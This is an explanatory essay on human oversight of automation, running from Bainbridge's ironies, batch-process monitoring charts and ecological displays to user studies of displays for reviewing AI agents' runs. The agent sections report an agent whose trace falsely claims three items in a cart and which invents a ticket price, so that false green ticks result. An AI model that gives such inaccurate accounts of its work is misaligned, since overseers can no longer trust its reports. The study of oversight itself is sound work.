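- A study of doctors who perform colonoscopies, conducted at several centres, reports a risk that they lose skill after exposure to AI. It bears most directly on skill loss, but it is observational, so other changes in the doctors' work could have contributed.
- A working paper found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays. Writing an essay is not the same as checking an agent's work, and brain connectivity is not a measure of how many errors someone catches.
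- Blog posts and an anonymous Reddit post describe supervising AI as tedious. They are evidence about attention more than knowledge, and they come from people who chose to write about it.
- A study of experienced developers found that they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. This shows how developers oversee agents now, but not that they used to do it better.

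The most direct test of Mitchell and colleagues' claim would be to measure how well the same people caught an agent's errors before and after months of use, and they describe no such study. Their argument is plausible because it follows from Bainbridge's account of how skills develop and fade, but they have not shown how large the effect is or how quickly it sets in.

Some of the loss may be avoidable if the overseer has to do part of the reasoning. Gawron describes an experiment by Kerstholt and Passenier in which 30 maritime students diagnosed disturbances on a ship with computer support. One version of the support required students to enter values for the affected subsystems, while the other made the diagnosis automatically. Both gave the same advice, but students took more incorrect actions with the automatic version. After the researchers removed the support, students who had entered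 the values themselves solved problems in a more structured way.

Mitchell and colleagues propose several kinds of training but did not test them. People would regularly do the underlying task without AI, learn what errors to expect and how to tell fluent output from correct output, and practise noticing when their attention is slipping. An organisation could also plant known errors in an agent's output and give people who miss them a break or retraining.

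Planted errors could provide the feedback that Bainbridge considered necessary for learning, if overseers found out afterwards what they had missed. But she warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Like simulated faults, planted errors are also limited to the kinds an organisation already knows about.

The EU AI Act assumes that overseers can acquire the competence they need. According to Mitchell and colleagues, Article 14 calls for people who can understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its outputs, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on automation, and intervene or override it. They object that governance frameworks barely address whether people can realistically do this at each decision. Monitoring for anomalies is the hardest of these skills to teach,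 because it depends on knowing what is normal.

### When the system changes

An overseer's knowledge of a particular agent may go out of date within months, when the developer replaces the underlying model. Research by Yin and others, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that methods for improving a model's reasoning also made it more prone to errors with tools, such as inventing a tool that does not exist. An overseer who had learned that the old model used tools dependably would then wrongly expect the same of a new model that seems more capable.

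Some laboratory evidence suggests that earlier learning can interfere with detecting failures. An earlier study by Wickens and Kessel, *The effects of participatory mode and task workload*, describes three people who worked in both manual and automatic modes. In manual mode, they detected failures less well than people in the later experiment who had learned that mode separately. Kessel and Wickens suggest that habits from the automatic mode had interfered. This compares two small experiments on moving a cursor, so it is only weak evidence about what happens when people switch between AI models.

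Knowledge of a task stays useful longer than knowledge of one agent's habits. A programmer who knows what a correct sorting function must do can check one written by any model. This favours training people in the work itself, at least for tasks that people can still do.

Pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX had expectations that no longer fitted the aircraft. It contained software that could push the nose down, intended to smooth out differences from earlier 737s, and pilots and airlines did not know the software existed. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes how the manufacturer insisted that pilots moving from earlier models should need no training. The software played a part in two fatal accidents, in which the pilots "didn't stand much of a chance", according to Hollnagel and Dekker.

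Hollnagel and Dekker nevertheless criticise training as a standard remedy. They trace this use of training to Paul Fitts, a founder of human-factors engineering, who in 1951 compared people unfavourably with machines. In their account, engineers saw training as a cheap way to make people fit the technology. They liken this to Procrustes, the robber of Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit his bed. Training can make people "shorter" by restricting them to what the procedure requires, or "longer" by extending what they can do.

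Hollnagel and Dekker's main objection is that designers imagine the work differently from how people actually do it. When hospitals introduced a new system for monitoring patients during heart operations, anaesthetic teams had to go through an elaborate set-up before each procedure to get a usable display, which they came to call the "normal" screen. A newcomer who had learned only the designers' version would have had the wrong idea of normal. Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that systems work because people adapt to such gaps between design and practice, and that training people to behave uniformly takes away the flexibility they need to adapt.

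The objection is strong against training for compliance, and Bainbridge made a similar point about teaching operators to follow instructions. It is much weaker against training that extends what people can do. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves blame the lack of training in the 737 MAX case, which meant pilots could not prepare for what the software might do.

Boeing could have taught pilots about the software because its engineers knew what they had built. But an AI agent's developers can teach an overseer only about the failures they already know of, and Mitchell and colleagues note that nobody can list all the action sequences and failures of a system designed to work without step-by-step instructions.

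## Can a display show an operator what the process should be doing?

Training gives the operator a remembered standard to compare the readings against. Bainbridge's alternative was a special display that shows the standard beside the readings. If a reactor should stay at 90 °C, for example, a gauge can have marks at 85 and 95, and the operator only has to check that the needle lies between them. Bainbridge thought this was simple for one fixed range but more complex for a batch process, because the tolerances change during the run. A computer would have to redraw the marks each time they changed.

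A recipe gives the computer the marks for the few variables it covers, but a plant may record 50 or more variables every few seconds, and nobody has written down how most of them should behave. A designer can estimate their normal behaviour from past batches, or use the laws of physics to work out which combinations of readings are possible.

### A reference trajectory from past batches

Nomikos and MacGregor described how to build a reference from records of successful batches, without a model of the chemistry, in *Monitoring Batch Processes Using Multiway Principal Component Analysis* (1994). They developed the method further in *Multivariate SPC Charts for Monitoring Batch Processes* (1995), using records from a DuPont polymer reactor. Statistical process control (SPC) compares a process with its own past performance.

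Suppose a plant has records of $I$ good batches, with readings of $J$ variables at $K$ moments in each. The method unfolds this three-dimensional block of numbers into a flat table with one row per batch and one column for each variable at each moment. For DuPont, 36 reference batches, 10 variables and 100 moments give 36 rows and 1,000 columns. The next step is to subtract each column's average and divide by its standard deviation:

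$$z_{ijk} = \frac{x_{ijk} - \bar{x}_{jk}}{s_{jk}}$$

Here $x_{ijk}$ is the value of variable $j$ at moment $k$ in batch $i$. The averages $\bar{x}_{jk}$ for one variable, in time order, form its average trajectory. This can serve as the $r(t)$ that the operator lacked.

Most of the variation over the course of a batch is common to every batch. Westerhuis, Kourti and MacGregor (1999), in *Comparing Alternative Approaches for Multivariate Statistical Analysis of Batch Process Data*, measured this in the DuPont records by adding up the squares of all the values. The total was 25,336 in the raw data, 2,201 after they subtracted a single overall average for each variable, and 26.3 when they subtracted the average trajectories instead. That remainder contains the differences between batches, which are what matter for monitoring.

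Those differences are still spread over 1,000 columns. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, summarises them with a few patterns that account for as much of the variation as possible. One pattern might be a reactor that runs warm early on and has high pressure later. The method then describes each batch by how strongly it follows each pattern:

$$z = \sum_{r=1}^{R} q_r\, p_r + e$$

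$p_r$ is a pattern, $q_r$ is the batch's score on it, and $e$ is whatever the $R$ patterns fail to reproduce. Nomikos and MacGregor used three patterns for the DuPont reactor. The operator can then follow two numbers instead of 10 separate traces:

$$T^2 = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \frac{q_r^2}{\lambda_r} \qquad\qquad \mathrm{SPE}_k = \sum_{j=1}^{J} e_{jk}^2$$

$\lambda_r$ is the variance of score $r$ among good batches. $T^2$ is large when a batch varies in a familiar way but by an unusual amount. The squared prediction error (SPE) is large when the latest readings do not fit the familiar patterns.

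Nomikos and MacGregor set the chart limits by running each good batch through the procedure as if it were new and recording the results. At any given moment, a good batch should have about a 1% chance of exceeding the 99% limit. Over 100 moments, the chance of at least one false alarm would be $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, if the moments were independent. Successive readings resemble each other, so the true chance is lower, but an operator should still expect an occasional point outside the limit in a good batch.

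### Two normal readings that are abnormal together

Suppose the temperature and pressure in a reactor normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. At some moment the temperature is 1.5 standard deviations above its average and the pressure is 1.5 below. About 13% of normal readings are at least that far from average, so neither gauge would attract attention. The two together give

$$T^2 = \frac{1.5^2 - 2(0.9)(1.5)(-1.5) + (-1.5)^2}{1 - 0.9^2} = \frac{8.55}{0.19} = 45$$

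With plenty of past data, the 99% limit for two variables is about 9.2, so this pair of readings is far outside it. If both readings had been 1.5 standard deviations above average, $T^2$ would have been only 2.4. To see the difference on separate gauges, an operator would have to remember how closely the two variables normally move together.

The example also shows why the method needs two charts. Temperature and pressure have one strong pattern, in which they move together, and one weak pattern, in which they move in opposite directions. If the monitor kept only the strong pattern, $T^2$ would be zero, because the readings do not follow that pattern at all. The SPE would be 4.5, nearly seven times its 99% limit of about 0.66.

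### Judging an unfinished batch

A score depends on a whole row of the table, but halfway through a batch, half of the row is empty. Nomikos and MacGregor considered three ways to fill it in. As an example, suppose the plant measures a single variable once early and once late, and there is one pattern, $p = (0.8, 0.6)$. The early reading is 2 standard deviations above average.

| Assumption about the rest of the batch | Late deviation | Score |
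|---|---|---|
| It returns to the average trajectory | 0 | 1.6 |
| It keeps its present deviation | 2 | 2.8 |
| It follows the pattern of past batches | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the last row, the early reading implies a score of $2/0.8 = 2.5$, so the predicted late deviation is $0.6 \times 2.5 = 1.5$.

Forecasting that the batch will return to average makes the scores respond slowly to an early fault, although the SPE responds quickly. Nomikos and MacGregor preferred to forecast from the pattern of past batches once at least 10% of the batch was complete, but they warned that this could give strange scores before then. Garcia Muñoz, Kourti and MacGregor later found in *Multivariate Forecasting of Batch Evolution for Monitoring and Fault Detection* that using past batches generally gave the most accurate forecasts, even near the start. However, they measured forecasting errors, and a more accurate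 forecast does not necessarily reveal a fault sooner.

### What the charts found in two reactors

Nomikos and MacGregor first tried the method on a simulated reactor making a rubber latex. They generated 50 good batches, each lasting 1,000 minutes, with readings of nine variables every five minutes. They also generated two faulty batches with too much of an impurity in a feed. In one, the impurity was 30% above normal from the start, and in the other it rose to 50% above normal halfway through.

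Both faulty batches produced latex just outside the specification, and plots of the individual variables looked normal. The charts flagged the batch with the initial impurity within 15 readings, or 75 minutes. The fault that began halfway through the other batch showed up most clearly in the SPE, because none of the good batches had a similar sudden change.

The DuPont reactor was a harder test because the faults were real. A batch took about two hours, but the laboratory result came 12 hours or more after it ended, so a chart that detected a fault during the batch would give much earlier warning. In batch 49, the squared prediction error (SPE) crossed its limit between time points 57 and 65. Two temperatures in the heating and cooling medium and two pressures had departed from their average trajectories, but they soon returned. The product was of borderline quality.

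DuPont had supplied 55 batches in all. The table sorts them by product quality and by whether Nomikos and MacGregor's analysis of the finished batches flagged them as unusual.

| | Quality outside or close to the limit | No quality problem reported |
|---|---|---|
| Singled out as unusual | 9 | 6 |
| Not singled out | 4 | 36 |

The analysis picked out 9 of the 13 poor or borderline batches. But Nomikos and MacGregor identified unusual batches partly by looking at plots after production had finished, then used the 36 unremarkable batches as their reference. So we can't use these counts to estimate how often a live alarm would be right, though they do show how much the measurements can reveal.

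The four batches that the analysis missed had ordinary readings throughout. Nomikos and MacGregor suggest causes such as poor raw materials, which none of the instruments measured. At another plant, the charts did not detect a problem with the product's surface because no instrument measured anything related to surface chemistry. A new sensor might help in such cases, but a better statistical method would not.

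Another limitation is that an unusual batch may not be a poor one. Six of the unusual batches had no reported quality problem, and Nomikos and MacGregor say that crossing a limit means only that a batch is behaving unusually, which may lead to a poor product.

### Where past batches are a poor guide

A process can behave in a new way and still be correct. DuPont took its reactor out of service for cleaning every several hundred batches, which changed how well it transferred heat. The first batches after cleaning would look abnormal compared with batches from a well-used reactor. A new catalyst would also require a new set of reference batches, and until the plant had made them, the charts would be little help in judging what was normal.

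Even a plant that never changes needs enough records of past batches. When there are few, Nomikos and MacGregor's formula raises the limit on $T^2$ to allow for uncertainty in the averages and correlations estimated from them. With two patterns, the formula gives these limits:

| Past good batches | 99% limit on $T^2$ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 98.6 |
| 10 | 21.4 |
| 36 | 11.2 |
| Very many | 9.2 |

With only five past batches, a $T^2$ of 45 would not cause an alarm. The temperature and pressure in the earlier example could move in opposite directions and the chart would still classify them as normal.

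Batches also have to line up in time, because a chart that compares readings minute by minute will report a fault in a batch that is only slow. The DuPont records came from a well-automated process in which every batch had the same length. Westerhuis and colleagues describe another plant where durations varied by up to 20%. They explain that reactions which give off heat can take longer in summer, when the cooling water is warmer.

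Engineers can replace the clock with a quantity that always rises from the same starting value to the same final value. At the plant with variable durations, they used the total amount of one ingredient fed so far, which aligned the batches almost perfectly. But this can hide that a process is running too fast or too slowly. If Morton had used temperature as its clock, a kettle that reached 100 °C far too soon would have appeared to be at the right temperature for its stage. The monitor would also have to check how long the kettle took to reach that temperature.

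If no such quantity exists, dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, can stretch and compress one batch's timeline to match another's. Westerhuis and colleagues consider it harder to use while a batch is still running. Doan and Srinivasan, in *Augmented dynamic PCA approach for online monitoring of multi–phase batch processes*, adapted it for live use and reported better monitoring of simulated penicillin production. They combined techniques because no single existing method handled all of uneven timing, unfinished batches and changes of phase. An AI agent's runs are even harder to line up because they have no fixed order of steps.

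### Showing what the physics permits

Past batches cannot show what is normal in a situation the plant has never been in. In 1992, Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen set out another approach, ecological interface design, in which the display shows the constraints that a process must obey. The name comes from research on how people and animals perceive their surroundings. Someone walking can see where it is safe to go from the way the scene flows past, and the display is meant to make a plant's limits visible in a similarly direct way.

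The designer first analyses the plant at several levels, from its purpose, through its flows of mass and energy, down to individual pumps and valves, and the display then shows these levels together. A conventional "mimic" display shows a diagram of the pipes and equipment with readings beside them, and the operator has to work out how the readings relate.

Vicente and Rasmussen illustrated their approach with DURESS, a simulated plant with two reservoirs that supply heated water. One reservoir is enough to show the idea. If 10 kg of water flows in each second and 8 kg flows out, conservation of mass requires

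$$\frac{dM}{dt} = 10 - 8 = 2 \text{ kg per second}$$

where $M$ is the mass of water in the reservoir. It should gain 120 kg every minute. An ecological display might draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows are equal and leans when they differ, so its slope shows how fast the level should change. If the line leans but the level stays still, 2 kg per second is unaccounted for. The tank may be leaking, or a sensor may be wrong.

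The operator can notice this without knowing what level the tank should have at that minute and without having seen a leak before. This is the residual of Sheikhi and colleagues shown as a graphic, and it has the same limitation: it cannot show that a controller is filling the tank to the wrong level. The display therefore also has to show the goal, and someone must have set that goal correctly.

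### Tests in a nuclear control room

Laboratory studies had found that ecological displays could help operators, but Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, in *Ecological Interface Design in the Nuclear Domain* (2008), saw the shortage of realistic tests as an obstacle to using the displays in nuclear plants. Designers, including Dinadis and Vicente in *Ecological interface design for a power plant feedwater subsystem* (1996), had already tried the approach on paper for parts of a power station. Two earlier experiments had tested university students, who may not behave like licensed operators.

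Researchers from Canada and Norway therefore designed displays for the turbine, condenser and feedwater systems of Forsmark 3, a Swedish nuclear plant. They used a full-scale simulation of a 1,300-megawatt reactor, according to Lau and Jamieson's *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor*. Six licensed crews from the plant took part in an experiment comparing the new displays with traditional ones.

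Burns, Jamieson and colleagues measured the crews' situation awareness. The ecological displays had an advantage only in events beyond those the plant was designed for, where operators could not rely on procedures. Procedures were available for the other events. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues measured how well the operators did their tasks. They found that the ecological displays had a marked advantage over mimic displays in monitoring for unanticipated events, and found no difference in the other types of task.

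These results fit the theory well. An operator following a procedure already knows what should happen, so another standard adds less. When no procedure applies, the operator can instead compare the readings with a display of the plant's mass and energy flows. TU Delft's *About our research* likewise recommends ecological displays for when learned procedures do not produce the required results.

But the two positive findings come from the same experiment, so they don't confirm each other independently. According to Salo and Norros, in *The effect of display type on process control performance*, the Halden Reactor Project and the University of Toronto were responsible for the displays, the experimental design and the statistical analysis, so the groups that designed the displays also helped evaluate them. The experiment had only six crews, so its null results for routine tasks don't rule out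 a modest benefit from ecological displays.

### Who checks the computer?

Bainbridge foresaw a problem with any display that relies on a computer to determine what the process should be doing. If the computer can generate the required values, she argued, it should also be able to do the monitoring and raise the alarms. The operator is unlikely to keep watching the screen anyway if the automatic control almost never fails. But if the computer does the monitoring, the operator has no obvious way of telling whether the computer is working correctly.

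Her objection is a decisive reason not to have people watch Nomikos and MacGregor's charts. The computer has already calculated the SPE and its limit, and it can compare them more reliably than a person can. Operators are needed after the alarm, to decide whether an unusual batch is a bad one. That may depend on facts missing from the data, such as whether maintenance staff have just cleaned the reactor. The computer can help by showing which variables contributed most to the alarm, as it did for batch 49, but Nomikos and MacGregor usually leave the diagnosis to engineers and operators.

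Bainbridge's question about checking the computer is harder to answer. Suppose a reactor's only thermometer reads 10 degrees too low, and both the controller and the display depend on it. At minute 30, the controller heats the reactor until the thermometer reads 55 °C. The true temperature is 65 °C, but the display shows the batch exactly on its reference trajectory, and a more accurate reference would not reveal the error.

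A second thermometer wired directly to a dial would show an operator what the process should be doing. Bainbridge mentions Jervis and Pope's proposal to use directly wired displays for the main process information and computer displays for quantitative detail, which she calls "ironic but sensible". This arrangement also leaves operators with something to read if the computer screens fail in an emergency. The dial can fail too, so someone has to check it. But two instruments that share no parts are unlikely to give the same wrong reading at the same time. If they disagree, one of them is wrong, although the disagreement doesn't show which one.

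An ecological display is somewhat easier to check because its standard is a physical law that the operator can apply independently, for example by subtracting an outflow of 8 from an inflow of 10. However, the flows on the screen still come from sensors and software, so an operator who checks only the arithmetic will miss a faulty flow meter.

Bainbridge also worried that a sophisticated display that is ideal in normal conditions may hide an abnormal condition as it develops. She speculated that a display that is very easy to understand might teach the operator little about the plant, because people remember information better when they have had to think about its meaning. She noted that such a display would still support fast reactions.

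### Is poor feedback the real fault?

In *The "Problem" of Automation*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman (1989) accepts that automation leaves people out of touch with the process, but he disagrees about the cause and blames poor feedback. He argues that autopilots of the time were intelligent enough to take over a task but not to keep the crew informed, so designers should make them either more intelligent or less.

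In 1985, a China Airlines 747 slowly lost power in its outer right engine. The autopilot compensated until it could do no more, and the aircraft rolled and fell 31,500 feet before the crew recovered it. Norman suggests that if the captain had handed control to the first officer instead, the first officer would probably have remarked that the aircraft needed more and more correction, and the crew would have started looking for the reason. From the captain's point of view, control is automatic in both cases, but only the first officer comments on what is happening.

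Norman also describes an accident in which a person, rather than a machine, gave no feedback. In 1979, a commuter aircraft came in too low at Cape Cod, Massachusetts. The first officer called this out, but the captain, who may already have been dead from a heart attack, did not answer. Since the captain rarely answered such calls, the first officer did not realise that anything was wrong. In United Airlines simulator tests, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach, and a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground. The other crew member took between 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise the problem and correct it.

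These cases support Norman's claim that a lack of feedback can cause trouble even without automation. They also show that replacing the autopilot with a person does not guarantee good feedback. In his thought experiment, Norman assumes a talkative first officer and a captain who listens. He planned to test it formally, but the paper gives no results.

His account of why feedback is missing is more convincing. A designer is finished once the automatic equipment performs its function, which it can do without displaying what it is doing. Only the operator needs feedback, and only when something unexpected happens.

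Norman recognised that making the information available is not enough. An autopilot physically moves the pilots' controls, so the crew of the 747 could in theory have noticed the position of the wheel. In an informal simulator re-enactment of a fuel leak, the second officer missed the turned wheel even though he had read the report of the original incident. An alarm for every instrument is no better, because the many single-threshold alarms in modern equipment are unreliable and distracting. Norman wanted something closer to the conversation of a good crew, but he admitted that nobody yet knew how to build it.

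Such a system would need to know how much correction is normal. Norman thought a competent programmer could easily supply this information for a particular problem, such as excessive use of the rudder, but that the general case was unsolved. Nomikos and MacGregor's method partly solves it for repeated batches. They point out that when a controller compensates for a fault, the charts can show its unusual actions even if the product remains acceptable. In the reactor with blocked cooling pipes, a cooling valve open to 63% instead of the usual 50% could cause an alarm while the temperature was still on target, provided the plant records the valve's position.

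Norman's remedy does not answer Bainbridge's question, because an autopilot that reports on its own corrections is still a computer monitoring itself. If its sensor is wrong, its reports will be wrong too. In the original fuel leak, which a crew reported in 1987, the second officer noticed that the number 3 tank was losing fuel although all three engines were drawing from number 2. The captain sent him to look out of a cabin window, and he saw fuel streaming off the wing.

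## Do displays of an AI agent's run help people find its mistakes?

The second officer in the fuel leak could check the gauges by looking at the wing. Someone who reviews an AI agent's run usually starts from the trace, the record of the run that the software displays. It may contain the agent's plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. The agent writes much of this text, so the trace is partly the agent's own account of what happened.

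In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors with such traces. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all using Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that can operate a web browser, run code and handle files. All six researchers had co-written the paper that introduced Magentic-UI, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad. The participants worked for a large technology company and already knew AI agents, so they were probably better at reviewing than most users.

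### Errors that people missed in the full trace

In the first study, each participant ran three tasks at once, because people who delegate work to an agent usually want to do something else meanwhile. Participants could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, the person and the agent together failed in 1 of 9 completed attempts at ordering a pizza, 5 of 10 at collecting tuna recipes from a website, and 10 of 12 at working out what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

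The failed pizza order shows that a trace can be false. The participant had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The participant read and believed the log's report of three items in the cart, but the browser had added only two.

The aquarium task went wrong less visibly. The family had two adults, a five-year-old and a two-year-old, and planned four visits in a year. If the two-year-old gets in free, the saving is

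$$S = 4(2a + c) - M$$

where $a$ is the price of an adult ticket, $c$ the price for the five-year-old and $M$ the cost of the annual passes. The agent often failed to find $c$ and estimated it. It also assumed that the family did not live in Washington state, whose residents pay less. With invented prices and passes at \$250, these choices matter a great deal:

| What the agent assumes | Adult ticket | Child ticket | Saving |
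|---|---|---|---|
| Non-residents, with the correct child price | \$40 | \$30 | \$190 |
| Non-residents, with a guessed child price | \$40 | \$20 | \$150 |
| Washington residents | \$30 | \$25 | \$90 |

A reviewer who checks the multiplication will find no mistakes in any row, and all three savings are believable. The guess about the child's ticket is off by \$10, which makes the answer wrong by \$40 because the family goes four times.

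Six of the 12 attempts contained an estimated child price, which only three participants noticed. Only two participants noticed the assumption about residency. Magentic-UI had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. Both wanted residents' prices, but the agent didn't supply them.

People overlooked problems less often than the 10 failures out of 12 suggest, because noticing a problem was not always enough to fix it. The marking was also lenient, accepting the agent's default choices, such as non-resident prices, unless the participant had asked for something else.

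Nobody had told the agent where the family lived, and its assumptions seem to have depended on how each website worked. It consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington when it used the Seattle Children's Museum site, which lists all its prices on one page. The aquarium's site makes buyers tick a box to claim residency, and there the agent consistently assumed that the family lived outside the state.

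### Three shorter displays

Participants complained that the full trace was long and repetitive, so Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three ways to shorten it.

- The flowchart shows the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. For the aquarium, it would lead from finding the ticket prices to finding the cost of the passes and then to the calculation.
- The citation display gives the answer and a short justification as ordinary text. Clicking on an underlined phrase opens the screenshot that supports it.
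- The specification display mostly leaves out the order of events. It lists the requirements that a correct answer has to meet, with a tick beside each one the agent has completed, and then the assumptions the agent made along the way.

Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, used each display to judge three finished tasks. The agent's answer was wrong in two of the three. Participants could say that the answer was correct, that it was wrong, or that they had too little information to tell. They could open the full trace at any time.

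| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages in the first column correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, which are too few to give a clear ranking. Each display also had its own tasks. The wrong answers shown with the flowchart were about family hikes in Yellowstone and files of the dog genome, while those shown with the specification display were about gyms near a park in New York and near a museum in West Virginia. The gym errors may have been easier to spot.

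The researchers also marked the displays differently, accepting "insufficient information" as a correct response for both of the citation display's wrong answers but for only one of the two in each of the other displays. People spent longer on the specification display and opened the full trace eight times while using it, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some of the specification display's advantage may have come from this extra reading.

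### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's approach seemed sensible. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable" and that they could have followed a similar one. Another trusted an answer because the agent had started in a logical way and visited the right website.

These reviewers could judge the agent's plan against how they would have done the task themselves, and the plan was often fine. In both good and bad runs of the aquarium task, the agent looks for a child's ticket price, multiplies it by four and subtracts the cost of the passes. In a bad run it makes up the price instead of finding it, but a box labelled with the name of the step looks the same either way.

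A sensible plan is therefore weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose that half of an agent's answers are right, and that a sensible plan lies behind 90% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. For a reviewer who sees a sensible plan, the probability that the answer is right should rise only from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.8} \approx 53\%$$

Agents that go wrong often have sensible plans, so the plan is limited evidence of whether an agent made a mistake. As agents get better at planning, more of their remaining errors will probably be in the execution, and a flowchart of the plan will be less useful to a reviewer.

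Participants also trusted answers because evidence was present, without always examining it. When a claim had more than one screenshot, several participants didn't open them all. But leaving out the process, as the citation display did, also caused problems. One participant found errors hard to trace because the text did not follow the order of the steps, so the participant could no longer treat an early mistake as a warning about everything after it.

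### A better display, and more misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification display with the full trace. Each requirement now had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found the information, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the relevant text and screenshot.

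Twelve new people each judged four answers with this display and four with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, correcting the main weakness of the second study. They asked people to spend about five minutes on each answer and to rate their confidence from 1 to 7.

Overall accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, or from 35 to 37 correct verdicts out of 48. The percentages and average confidence ratings in the paper also imply how the verdicts were divided:

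| Agent's answer | Reviewer's verdict | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 13 (confidence 3.5) | 13 (confidence 4.2) |
| Wrong | Right | 11 (confidence 3.6) | 11 (confidence 4.8) |
| Right | Right | 22 (confidence 5.0) | 24 (confidence 4.7) |
| Right | Wrong | 2 (confidence 1.5) | 0 |

Reviewers caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the ordinary trace or the new display. Accuracy improved with the new display only because reviewers accepted two more right answers. They also found errors faster with it, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

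The new display's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted an answer were much less confident when it was wrong (3.6) than when it was right (5.0), so a manager could have asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure. With the new display, the ratings were 4.8 for wrong answers and 4.7 for right ones, so confidence no longer helped identify wrong answers.

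Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested twelve people, which is too few to settle the question. They report effects as Hedges' $g$, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. For overall accuracy, $g$ was 0.18 (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 0.94), so the display could have made people somewhat less accurate or much more accurate. For confidence in missed errors, $g$ was 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88). That interval barely excludes zero, and the calculation treats the verdicts as independent although one person could have contributed several.

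The participants could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. This may have made the results for the two displays more similar. Several said they would not go to that much effort in everyday life, where the display would matter more.

### Where the ticks came from

A list of requirements gives the user a partial standard for checking the answer. The answer is right if it meets every requirement and the user can accept every assumption. The requirements can come from the task itself, before the agent starts, so they need not depend on what the agent does.

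The ticks did depend on the agent, because the researchers deliberately followed its reasoning when they prepared the displays by hand. If the trace wrongly claimed that the agent had met a requirement, the requirement got a green tick. This was realistic, since current interfaces also pass on the agent's claims, but it meant that the ticks could reveal only the failures that the agent had recognised. As with the reactor that had a single faulty thermometer, an agent that misreads a price without noticing will produce both a wrong answer and a green tick from the same misreading.

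Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the conspicuous green ticks contributed to the false confidence. One participant distrusted the ticks because the system seemed "100% confident" about everything. Another accepted an answer because the plan, requirements and assumptions all made sense, again judging the approach rather than how the agent carried it out.

The ticks still had some value. In the second study, one participant ranked the specification display first because it showed what the agent could not find, while the other two displays gave an impression of confidence throughout.

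Listing the agent's assumptions is more promising, because the user often knows something that the agent does not. A family knows whether it lives in Washington, for example, and can check that assumption in a second once the display mentions it. But this works only for assumptions that are listed, and two participants worried that a short list meant something was missing. A person wrote the lists in these studies, and software that produced them would make mistakes of its own.

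A list of what the agent did cannot show which sources it failed to consult. One participant said they could check only individual facts and trusted that the agent's search had been complete.

Users also changed what they would accept while the agent was working. Some added dishes to their order after seeing the menu. One noticed that the agent had returned five of six tuna recipes and decided that this was "probably good enough". The aquarium charges different prices on different days, and the three people who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekend prices only. All three are reasonable, and none of them was in the original request.

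In the first study, the researchers dealt with this by adjusting their marking to each user's changes. In the later studies they chose questions with one accepted answer, but three participants in the third study still disagreed with the agent's assumptions. Users can't list all their requirements at the start of tasks like these, because they work out part of what they want by looking at the results. A plausible result may then influence the standard they use to judge it.

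### Larger gains on easier questions

Other controlled tests of new displays found much larger benefits. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, turned a coding agent's log into an interactive diagram. Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), in *AgentGUI*, built a dashboard for agents that run for a long time. *AgentStepper* (2026) describes a tool for developers that steps through a run and shows every change the agent makes to the code. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, had a language model write structured explanations of failed runs. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, studied worked solutions to maths problems, which raise a similar difficulty to agent runs.

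| Test | People | What they had to do | Accuracy with ordinary display | Accuracy with new display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues | 20 | Answer multiple-choice questions about a run and its errors | 76% | 95% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 8 | Look up facts about a run | 80% | 93% |
| *AgentStepper* | 12 | Explain what an agent did | 64% | 67% |
| *AgentStepper* | 11 | Find the bug that made an agent fail | 17% | 60% |
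| Joshi, technical users | 10 | Find the cause of a known failure | 42% | 89% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 125 | Find planted errors in maths solutions | 73.5% | 80.6% to 85.6% |

Most of these tasks are easier than deciding whether an agent's answer is right. People using Zhao and colleagues' dashboard looked up facts such as how long the agent had spent on each activity. They took 90 seconds per question instead of 145, which is useful, but every answer was on the screen. The aquarium agent guessed the child price, and a reviewer who looked it up would find that figure just as quickly as a real one.

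In the bug-finding tests, people knew from the start that the run had failed. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) also began with failed runs, and gave participants in its main study a summary of the errors earlier participants had found. Such tests suit developers repairing an agent, but they don't show whether a reviewer would have suspected a failure without being told, or how often a display would lead people to reject good work.

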